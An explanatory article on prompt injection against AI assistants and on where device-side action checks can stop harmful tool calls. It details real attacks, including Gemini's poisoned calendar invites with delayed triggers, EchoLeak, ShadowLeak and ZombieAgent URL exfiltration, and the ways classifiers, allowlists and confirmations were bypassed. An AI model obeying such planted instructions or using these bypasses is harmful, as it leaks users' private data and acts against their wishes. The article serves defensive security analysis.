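# Prompt injection and compromised cloud backends: what action checks on the user's device can stop

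## How requests travel between assistant, cloud and device

An AI assistant is a language model together with the software that lets it read a user's data and act for the user, for example by searching an inbox or paying for a ticket. The model often runs in a data centre, while the apps, files and logged-in accounts it works with are on a phone, in a browser or on a computer. The backend consists of the servers that run the model and the code around it, including any server that relays messages to them.

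Someone can write instructions into a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and an assistant that reads them may carry them out as if the user had given them. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. An attacker could also take over the cloud backend, and would then not need to trick the assistant. In both cases the attacker usually wants to send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration, or to trigger an action the user never wanted. One remedy is an action check, a test on the user's device, outside the model that made the request, that allows, blocks or asks about an action before it happens. It can only work on requests that pass through the device.

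### One request, message by message

Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail". Software on the device sends the backend the user's words and a list of tools the model may use, such as one that reads mail and one that sends it. The model cannot open the mailbox, so it returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named action with given arguments. Here, the call names the mail-reading tool and gives today's date. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a call as a name plus labelled values, which in its mail-sending example are "to" and "body".

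The device's software parses the call, runs the search and finds, say, twelve emails. It then sends the backend a second, much larger request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, this request contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result, so the text of all twelve emails now travels to the cloud. The model then either writes the summary or returns another call, in which case the software repeats these steps. A single reply can contain several calls.

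"The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it. It makes a request, and ordinary code on the device carries out the action. A developer who wants an action check puts it in that code.

Some tools give the device no chance to check a call before it runs. Anthropic runs web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the model may make several calls there before the application gets a reply. By the time the application receives a record of those calls, they have usually finished. A mail tool that runs in the cloud would work the same way, because the device would send a one-sentence request and receive a summary, with nothing to check in between.

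### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

By the second request, the conversation contains both the user's sentence and the twelve emails. A person would read the sentence as an instruction and the emails as material to work on, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database its commands and data separately so that it can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C therefore prefers to treat the model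 as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party can steer, and advises designers to limit what it can do.

Developers label each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to treat tool output as information only. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how models represent these labels internally. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model assigns to each token. The training text was identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they were run on text whose style and label disagreed, their results followed the style, and text that sounded like the user registered as the user's even under a tool's label. Across 1,000 attempts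 to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

There is also a theoretical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider someone who tries to guess, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guesser errs with probability

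P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.98 the guesser is still wrong once in a hundred tries. The result is narrower than it may sound. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "send" has the same starting representation in an order and in an email. For words in context, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. So the theorem rules out a perfect guarantee from inside a model of this design, and it leaves open how rare the errors could become. It does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

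A model that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would not be much use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is asked to summarise a software bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and sensibly reads that report too. Tool manuals also contain instructions from outside. These instructions differ from an attack in where they came from and how much they change the task, neither of which is a property of the wording.

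### Three positions for an attacker

The weakest attacker can only write something the assistant reads. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark of such attacks, defines what this attacker can do. They plant text beforehand, in a place that someone in their role normally controls. They cannot edit the user's request, watch the model's reasoning or intercept a tool call, and they do not know exactly what the user will ask. In the mail example, they control one of the twelve emails and can affect anything else only through the model. The device still has unaltered copies of everything else: the user's sentence, the other emails, the sender of each, and the tool call the model produced after reading them. If the tool runs on the device, a check has about as much evidence in this case as it will ever have.

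Someone who controls the backend can read every message the device sends and rewrite every message it receives. They can write a tool call by hand, with no need to hide instructions from anyone, and its format would not show that no model produced it. They can also falsify the summary or the stated reason for sending an email, which is a reason for the device to build any confirmation (a question the user must answer before an action runs) from the call's actual arguments. The device keeps the user's request as typed and its own copy of the mail. It also receives the forged call before the action runs and can refuse it.

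The device cannot recall the twelve emails after sending them to the backend as a normal part of the work. An attacker who copies them from there sends nothing back through the device, so any protection has to come before the upload. The device can send less, or it can demand attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software the server is running.

An attacker in the third position needs neither the model nor the device. If the mail tool runs in the cloud, the backend needs standing access to the mailbox, so it stores an access key that the mail provider accepts in place of the user's password. A thief who obtains the key can send requests directly to the mail provider and download the mailbox. The device receives no tool call, so its action check never runs. The theft leaves traces in the mail provider's logs, and revoking the key stops further access.

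### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for which assistants are worth attacking. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data away. If an assistant has all three, anyone who can put text in front of it can make it steal private data.

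Email access alone is usually enough to meet all three conditions, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and a mail tool can usually send messages. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to answer overnight email, and one of the messages leads it to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker.

The rule is useful because removing any one capability stops the theft. To summarize today's mail, an assistant needs access to private data and untrusted content, both of which are in the emails, but it does not need to send anything. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers got data out of commercial assistants. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left.

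The ways data can leave are hard to count, though, because any web request can carry it, including one that loads a picture or follows a link the user clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which the app loaded an invisible image whose web address contained the user's conversation. Fetching the image sent that text to the attacker's server. A check limited to calls to a mail-sending tool would not have stopped this.

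The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant can do harm without leaking private data, for example by deleting the wrong files or paying an inflated refund.

### What an action check takes in and gives back

An action check can be written as a function:

check(action, arguments, provenance, device state) → allow, ask or block

For an outgoing email, the action is "send mail" and the arguments are the recipient and the body. Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, used to decide what may be done with it. For example, the user might have typed the recipient's address, or it might have come from the contacts app or a received message. Device state is the other information the device holds at that moment, such as what the user asked for, what the assistant has read since, and which calls have already run.

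That last input changes as the assistant works, so the check has to keep track of it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines such a check as a monitor with a starting state and two functions. One function takes the current state, the tool and the argument values, and returns a response and a new state. The other updates the state after each step the assistant takes. In the simplest monitor, the state is the set of tools the assistant may still use, and reading untrusted content removes some of them. In the mail example, the assistant would lose the sending tool as soon as it opened the first email. David C gives the same idea as a rule of thumb, crediting an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.

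*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of the system, explains why a check needs "ask" as well as "yes" and "no". The check can often trace where data came from only approximately, and nobody can write down the user's intentions in advance. A check limited to yes and no would therefore tend to either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Asking the user helps avoid this, but Christodorescu and colleagues reject a confirmation for every page an assistant visits, since users may have neither the expertise nor the patience to judge each one. OpenAI reserves such questions for consequential steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

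A reference monitor is a check that stands between programs and everything they may access. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have held it to three conditions: every request must pass through it, the programs it checks must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. *Causality Laundering* (2026) shows how one current design tries to meet these conditions. Its checker is the only route between the model's software and the tools, runs as a separate process whose rules the assistant cannot edit, and consists of four layers of fixed rules, any of which can block a call.

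In practice, the first condition fails most visibly. Tools that run on the backend bypass the device's check, and so does a thief with a stored key. The condition can also fail on the device, as it did with the invisible image. *Kairos* puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the machine because a check on tool calls covers only the actions that an assistant declares.

Christodorescu and colleagues report a tampering attack on Amp, a coding assistant, in which injected instructions led it to edit its own settings file and add commands to its allowlist, the list of commands it may run without asking. The equivalent mistake on a phone would be to let the backend supply the rules for the on-device check, because whoever took over the backend could rewrite them.

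The check must be small enough to verify, which counts against using a second language model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic monitor may refuse improper requests 99% of the time but still let an attacker through the other 1%, and that no one can prove it will always enforce its rules. A few hundred lines of ordinary code can be proved to do so, but they cannot interpret a paragraph of English. This trade-off matters a good deal when the attack is in the arguments of a requested action.

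### The mail request, checked twice

An injection can change a tool call in two ways. The assistant may run a different action from the one the task needs (a changed action), or run the right action with the attacker's values (a changed argument). Comparing the two requires a task that involves sending something, so in the second and third rows below the user also wants the summary sent to a colleague, Alice.

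| Case | What the user asked | Call that reaches the check | Source of the recipient's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed action | Summarise today's mail | Send mail: a bank statement, to a stranger | Text of an incoming email |
| No attack | Summarise today's mail and send it to Alice | Send mail: the summary, to Alice | Contacts |
| Changed argument | Summarise today's mail and send it to Alice | Send mail: the summary, to the attacker | Text of an incoming email |

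The changed action is easy to catch. Summarizing mail only requires reading it, so a crude allowlist containing only "read mail" would block the call to send, without checking the recipient. This works only if the user asked for something specific. OpenAI warns against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Such requests both leave the model vulnerable to injection and defeat the check, because any action might be what the user wanted and so none looks out of place.

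In the changed-argument case, the attacker's email might state that Alice has a new address. The resulting call has the same action and body as the legitimate one, and its recipient is a well-formed address. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes more generally that restricting the set of tools doesn't help when the attack and the task use the same tool. Asking the user to confirm the call might stop the attack if the user remembers Alice's real address.

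*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a checker that uses the remaining clue, which is in the last column. In a similar example from the paper, an assistant must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before the assistant starts, the application declares that the recipient must come from a particular directory lookup and the body from a particular clean-up step. The assistant then refers to stored values by name instead of typing them out. When it proposes to send the email, the checker fetches the stored values, compares the recipient with the address that the directory returned, and rejects any other address. The checker also uses up the single permitted attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed send cannot be retried.

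The same system labels each value with how sensitive it is and whether its source is trusted. When the model combines several values, the result takes the highest sensitivity among them and counts as trusted only if all of them do. A summary of twelve emails is therefore as private as the most private email, and untrusted if any of them is. By default, such a summary should not go to anyone, so somebody has to write an exception to allow sending it to Alice.

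Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot enforce a rule missing from the application, and that it will approve the wrong address if an attacker compromises the directory.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much harder changed arguments are to stop. Their benchmark has 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a task already under way. In one, a buyer's evidence in a dispute gives the refund as $1,074.99, but the platform's own record authorises $899.99. A false statement about the amount can be enough, even if the planted text contains no instruction. Averaged over five models, 17.0% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and 15.4% succeeded against a defence that restricts tools and arguments by a policy written for each task. The reduction was small because the attacks mostly use tools that the task requires. A provenance-based defence, which accepts a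 recipient or an amount only from trusted fields, cut the rate to 1.3%, but assistants using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for that defence themselves, so better ones might reduce this loss, but some loss is plausible because real tasks often need values from other people's messages.

In 38 of the 90 cases, the harmful value was free text, such as the body of an email. The recipient of such an email can be correct and come from the right source while the body contains a false sentence that the model composed from everything it had read.

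## Gemini and the malicious calendar invitations

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker who could only send someone a calendar invitation could switch on the boiler in that person's home. The researchers hid instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents that Google's assistant Gemini would read. After the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule or mail, Gemini opened windows, started a Zoom video call, deleted an appointment and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, but they did so on the live web app, mobile app and Gemini-powered Google Assistant.

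They count 14 scenarios but did not newly demonstrate all of them. They cite an earlier attack for planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, and they argue that phishing and a self-spreading email worm are possible by extension from attacks they had shown.

### From an invitation to a running boiler

The attacker needs the victim's email address to send an invitation whose title contains the instructions. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to have kept the default. Even if a user accepts only known senders, a colleague or a jealous partner may count as one. The user may also never see the instructions. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* describes a version of the attack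 in which they were hidden behind the calendar's "show more" button.

The malicious invitation has no effect until the user asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents, each with its own tools. The calendar agent fetches the events and returns their titles, including the one the attacker wrote. Google had allowed only the orchestrator to start agents, and had kept agents from sharing anything with it except their output. Because the titles were part of that output, the attacker's text still reached the orchestrator, which could start any agent.

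The hidden text instructed Gemini to wait for a common polite reply before acting. After Gemini listed the events and the user thanked it, the orchestrator started the Google Home agent, which turned on the boiler. With a different invitation title, the same steps opened the windows or switched the lights. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment, where the lights went out and the shutters over four windows rolled up together.

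This is a changed action, and the phone had good evidence against it. The user had asked about the calendar and said thank you, without mentioning a boiler. It is unclear whether the phone could have used this evidence, because neither the researchers nor Google say whether a Google Home command passes through the phone or goes directly from Google's servers to the appliance. The last step of the Zoom and browser attacks does have to happen on the phone. These attacks rely on the operating system's permission to open other apps, so they work only on Android.

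### Why the attack waited for a reply

Google already defended against the direct version of this attack. Gemini generally would not run certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Rehberger got around this by planting an instruction that takes effect only when the user next gives an expected reply.

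A check that looks at one turn at a time will pass both halves of such an attack. While Gemini reads the calendar, it takes in untrusted text but makes no sensitive tool call, so the check has nothing to block. When the user says "thanks", Gemini makes a sensitive call, but the newest text came from the user, so the call looks like a response to a trusted person. The malicious title is still in the model's context, but the check ignores it because it arrived in an earlier turn.

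Rehberger proposes that once untrusted data has entered a conversation, all sensitive tools should require confirmation in every later turn. This rule would have caught the boiler attack. It would also ask users for confirmation often, since many useful conversations begin with someone else's email or document.

The check may also need to keep its record for longer than one conversation. Rehberger used the delay to store false facts about the user in Gemini's long-term memory, including an age of 102, and they carried over into later chats. A check that started each chat with an empty record would treat those facts as if the user had supplied them.

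Rehberger reported the memory flaw to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying trick. Google assessed the risk as low in both likelihood and impact.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues disagreed about the likelihood. They adapted a risk-assessment standard from the car industry, ISO/SAE 21434, which gives each scenario an impact score and a likelihood score and combines the two in a matrix. The impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Under their rules, nearly all the attacks come out as

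likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

In order, the scores are for equipment (a laptop), expertise (that of a computing graduate), opportunity (any time), knowledge (the victim's email address), preparation (under a day) and what the user must do (make a common request). Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

| Scenarios | Rating without the proposed defences | Rating with them |
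|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%, though the paper gives 73%) are initially rated high or above. Each rating reflects only the scenario's worst harm. The window attack is rated critical for the harm to privacy, because someone could photograph the resident at home. The researchers rate the danger of burglary one step lower.

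The right-hand column is the researchers' own estimate for an assistant with five defences they propose. They did not build or attack such an assistant, and the column does not measure Google's fixes. The first four defences are to keep agents' contexts separate, stop one tool call from setting off others, filter inputs and outputs with fixed rules, and ask for confirmation when an operation involves outside data. The fifth is to run each session twice, with and without the outside data, and consult the user if the results differ. In the boiler case, the run without the invitation would presumably end with a polite reply and no call to Google Home, so the difference would be obvious.

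Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker facing all five defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. These assumptions lower the average of the six scores to 7/6, or about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any score would raise every medium rating in the table to high.

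"Likelihood" here also means how easy an attack is to mount. The researchers published videos of working attacks but no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack activates only if Gemini retrieves the malicious event, which is not guaranteed.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. That June, in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), its security team described five layers of defence:

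- Content classifiers, which are separate models trained to detect malicious instructions, filter emails and files before Gemini uses them.
- Security instructions placed around the content remind Gemini to keep to the user's task.
- Link handling removes suspicious addresses from Gemini's answers with the help of Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Gemini also does not display images from external addresses.
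- Confirmations precede some risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event.
- Notices tell the user when a defence has stopped something.

In a statement in an appendix to the study by Nassi and colleagues, Google extends confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data (mail, calendar and documents), several apps at once, or control of a device. That description covers the boiler, the windows and the Zoom call. Google also reran the original attacks with many variations and found its defences robust, but it gives no figures. It calls the researchers' scenarios "theoretical", although one of their attacks turned on a boiler.

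Neither text describes any of these defences as running on the phone. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a "centralized Policy Engine" governs the confirmations, the link handling and the limits on chains of tool calls, and that Google can change them quickly through configuration. The engine sounds like server software, although Gavish does not say where it runs. This hardly matters when the attacker can only send an invitation, but an attacker who controlled the backend could presumably switch off any confirmation that the backend requests.

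Google's advice to other companies is more specific. In Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, Google tells app makers to show a confirmation dialog before their app sends a message or makes a call that a model suggested. An app can do this in its own code on the phone.

### Two later attacks

Yair then tested the new defences with instructions delivered in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair infers that Google had added a check on whether the user's "yes" makes sense as permission, given Gemini's last message. Gemini refused the old delayed trigger in every attempt, but Yair still opened the windows by getting a "yes" from a user who had not understood the question. A consent check must therefore establish what the user was actually asked.

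Unlike the 2025 calendar attacks, the new attack also made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 PM. The memory is tied to the user's account, so a notification on a phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet or a smart speaker.

Yair reported all this on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google asked the researchers to print its statement, and described finding the weakness by trial and error. That account fits poorly with the 2025 estimate, which assumed months of work and a processor cluster, although Google's defences were not the five that the estimate covered.

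On 14 November 2025 Google confirmed that an improved content classifier had mitigated the attacks. Google made the change on its servers, so no app update was needed, according to The Hacker News (2026). TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that the researchers found no evidence of real-world exploitation. The published fix improves detection of the injected text, but SafeBreach mentions no change in how Gemini obtains consent, so an injection that the classifier missed might still get through.

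The other attack, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), again used the calendar. It exploited a flaw, since mitigated, that the security company Miggo found. Instructions in an invitation's description took effect when the user asked about the day's meetings. Gemini then copied the private details of those meetings into a new event, as Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) explains. The data left through the calendar itself, so a defence that examined only links or calls to other apps would have missed it.

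### Which check would have stopped which action

A confirmation prompt suits the home devices well. Most people would probably refuse if their phone displayed "Turn on the boiler?" just after they had said "thanks" for a list of meetings. If the phone writes the question itself and accepts only an answer to that question, the prompt should also defeat Yair's later attack, which depended on Gemini writing the question.

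A rule that no action may follow from calendar text would stop the boiler attack without asking the user to confirm anything, but it would also block reasonable requests such as "turn the heating on an hour before my first meeting". A narrower rule could require the user's own words to cover the kind of action and let the calendar supply only details such as the time. This would allow the heating request and still block the boiler attack. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), which announces the feature, assures users that "Automations begin with your command". The calendar attacks also began with a command, so the check has to determine what that command covers.

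Deleting an event involves only the calendar agent, so a ban on one agent setting off another would not stop it. Asking the user to confirm would work here, and deletion is Google's own example of an action to confirm. Miggo's attack is harder to catch this way, because creating an event looks harmless. The user would have to see the new event's full description and notice that it contained details of other meetings. The calendar is also stored on Google's servers, so events could be deleted or created there without any request reaching the phone.

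People ask assistants to join Zoom meetings from calendar invitations, so the calendar is often a legitimate source for the link, and checking the source alone would not distinguish the attack from normal use. The phone would also have to check that the user had asked to join a meeting, which saying "thanks" does not do. Yair's 2026 attack started a Zoom video stream again despite Google's link check, which shows that such a check must test what the link finally opens.

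The attack that stole meeting titles put them in the web address. A phone could refuse to open any address that contained private data Gemini had just read, though an attacker who could get the text encoded might evade a simple comparison. The location attack needs no stolen text, because opening any page reveals the phone's network address, which the site's owner can use to estimate the phone's location. For that attack, the phone would have to ask whether the user wanted a page opened.

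Some of the attacks never produce a harmful tool call. Gemini reads out abuse, recommends an investment or, in Yair's later work, announces a message that a trusted contact never sent. An action check has nothing to test in these cases, and Google relies on its classifiers to catch the injected text first. For the fake messages, the phone still has the original notification and could show it beside Gemini's version.

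## ShadowLeak and EchoLeak: two thefts of email

Google has not said whether Gemini's command to a boiler passes through the user's phone, but the route is known for two attacks that security companies disclosed in 2025. In each, one email from a stranger led an assistant to put private data into a web address. The user's browser requested that address in EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. In ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers requested it without involving the user's device.

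As in the image attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, the web address contained the stolen data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly log the addresses requested from them. An attacker who owns the site therefore only has to read the log to get the data.

### EchoLeak: out through the browser

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. It searches these for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the research team Aim Labs exploited that search. The attacker, who needed no account at the victim's company, sent an employee a long email covering many workplace topics, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it for an ordinary question. Copilot then read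 the email alongside internal documents and followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information available.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. Anything in Copilot's input was at risk, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved.

The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but its answers could contain images, which a browser fetches without a click.

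The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed this email, which read like a message to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser also enforced a content security policy, a rule that let Copilot's page load images only from listed sites. This stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but the list included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request, including the secret, to the attacker.

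The user would have noticed a broken image at most. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published it on 11 June in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no affected customers.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first known zero-click flaw in a major AI application, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. Whether it was the first depends on which earlier attacks count. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls telling OpenAI in early 2023 about a zero-click leak through images. He also reported it to Microsoft, which restricted images in Bing Chat that May. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious content or could take only certain data.

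### ShadowLeak: out through OpenAI's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. It can read the web and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. One email, from the personnel department, contained the employee's name and home address. Another, from the attacker, contained instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. Deep Research read both emails and opened a URL on the attacker's server with the name and home address encoded in it. It did not ask the user first, and nothing appeared on the screen.

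Getting an assistant to open a page was harder than getting it to display an image. The model refused Radware's early requests, and at one point it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The final version of the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests because the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that screened it. A filter that looks for readable private data is therefore not enough.

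OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a lower rate. It quotes text that matches an email Radware published and says the attack worked 50% of the time with the same user request. Neither company gives the number of attempts. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one a day after its first report, so the two figures may describe different versions. Even at a 50% success rate, an attacker whose first email failed could send another.

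Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Where the device takes part

| Step | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email arrives | Company mailbox at Microsoft | Gmail, on Google's servers |
| The user asks a question | **User's device** | **User's device** |
| The assistant collects the email and the private data | Microsoft's servers | OpenAI's servers, directly from Gmail |
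| The model puts the data into a web address | Microsoft's servers, as an image in the answer | OpenAI's servers, as a call to the browsing tool |
| Software requests that address | **User's device**, on displaying the answer | OpenAI's servers |
| The data reaches the attacker | From a Teams server | From OpenAI's servers |

In EchoLeak, the complete address reached the device before the attacker had received anything. A client that didn't load outside images in an assistant's answers would have stopped the automatic leak, but users would have lost useful pictures. The client would also have had to block or question links, because an earlier version of the attack relied on the user clicking one. More selectively, it could have checked the whole address, which named a Teams server but contained a second address belonging to a stranger.

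A check limited to tool calls would again have missed the request. A confirmation prompt that named only the site could also fail, because most people would presumably agree to load a picture from Microsoft Teams.

Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. This does not rule out a client-side fix, but either Microsoft would have had to build the stricter rule into Copilot's page or apps, or the targeted company would have had to add its own software to filter the browser's requests.

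In ShadowLeak, the user's device only sent a harmless question and later received a report. The tool call that leaked the email ran inside OpenAI's data centre. Radware lists company web gateways, monitoring software on the device and browser security policies among the defences that could not detect it. The stolen email did not pass through the device either, because the user had already given OpenAI's servers access to Gmail.

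The device could last have intervened when the user chose to combine Gmail with web access. That combination completed the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The device could have warned the user about it, but had no evidence of an attack. The same warning would apply to many other sources, because Radware expects the method to work through shared documents, calendar invitations and any other connected service that supplies text.

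Radware's preferred remedy is a monitor that compares the assistant's actions with the user's original goal. To catch ShadowLeak, the monitor would have to run where the browsing tool runs. It would have had good evidence there, because the destination came from an incoming email and the user had asked only for a report.

### When a permitted site passes data on

The allowlist in EchoLeak determined whether the page could load an image from Teams, but it could not control what Teams did next. A permitted site can pass data on in two ways, and the device has different evidence in each case.

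A redirect from a permitted site sends the browser to another address. The browser makes the next request itself, so a check on the device can test the new address too. A check that tests only the starting address will miss the new one. Tenable (2025) found this problem in an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check, which always approved bing.com. Links in Bing's search results start at bing.com and redirect to the sites listed, including any site an attacker gets indexed.

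With forwarding, the browser makes one approved request, and the permitted site then fetches the second address from its own servers, where the browser's rules don't apply. A check on the device can stop this only at the first request, by recognising the service as a forwarder or by finding the destination hidden in the address.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same problem a year later in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put an email's title, which might include a security code, into an image address. This time the forwarder was a Bing image-search service, and bing.com was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025.

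Copilot also had a step that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already sent the request. A client-side check therefore has to run before each request. Varonis advises companies to assume that data could leak through any permitted site that fetches URLs on behalf of others. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

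Chat apps can leak data in a similar way. When an assistant replies through Telegram or Slack, the app may fetch a preview of any link in the reply, and PromptArmor warns that this fetch sends the same kind of request as a click. If the chat company's servers build the preview, a rule in the user's browser will not apply.

### OpenAI's link check

ChatGPT has had some form of link check since December 2023, when its interface began querying a server to check whether an image was safe before displaying it (Willison, 2023). The device held back the image, but the backend determined whether it was safe. The protection also worked only in apps that sent this query, and Rehberger found that the Mac and iPhone apps at first did not send it.

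The version that OpenAI described in January 2026 checks whether the exact address was already public, not whether the site is reputable. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and ChatGPT can open it automatically. If the crawler has not recorded the address, OpenAI either tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

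This handles forwarding better than an allowlist of sites does. An address that combines a Teams service, an attacker's server and a stolen secret would not be in the index, even if Teams is trusted. Redirects are also less dangerous. If the full starting address was public before the conversation, a redirect to an attacker's site reveals that someone opened it but adds no private text.

By March 2026 OpenAI was applying the check, which it calls Safe Url, in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the route ShadowLeak had used. OpenAI writes that when a request would send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The user can then judge the request by more than the site's name, although encoded data would still be hard to recognise.

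The index may not include some legitimate links, such as a page published an hour ago or a document link made for one customer. The user may then get a warning or a different source. OpenAI rejected a strict list of trusted sites partly because people who see frequent warnings can learn to click through them, and its own check could have the same effect if the index has too many gaps.

The check also doesn't prevent the injection itself, so a malicious page can still mislead the assistant. Embrace The Red warns that a developer at OpenAI may build a new feature without using the check.

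### The Memory Heist

Before OpenAI adopted the full check for Deep Research, it tried a simpler rule that let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a 100% success rate against that rule. The attack works because the choice of which unaltered address to open can carry information. OpenAI fixed this flaw on 16 December 2025, almost three months after Radware reported it.

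The size of such a leak has a simple limit. If an assistant makes k visits and can choose among n pages each time, the sequence of pages reveals at most

k × log₂ n bits

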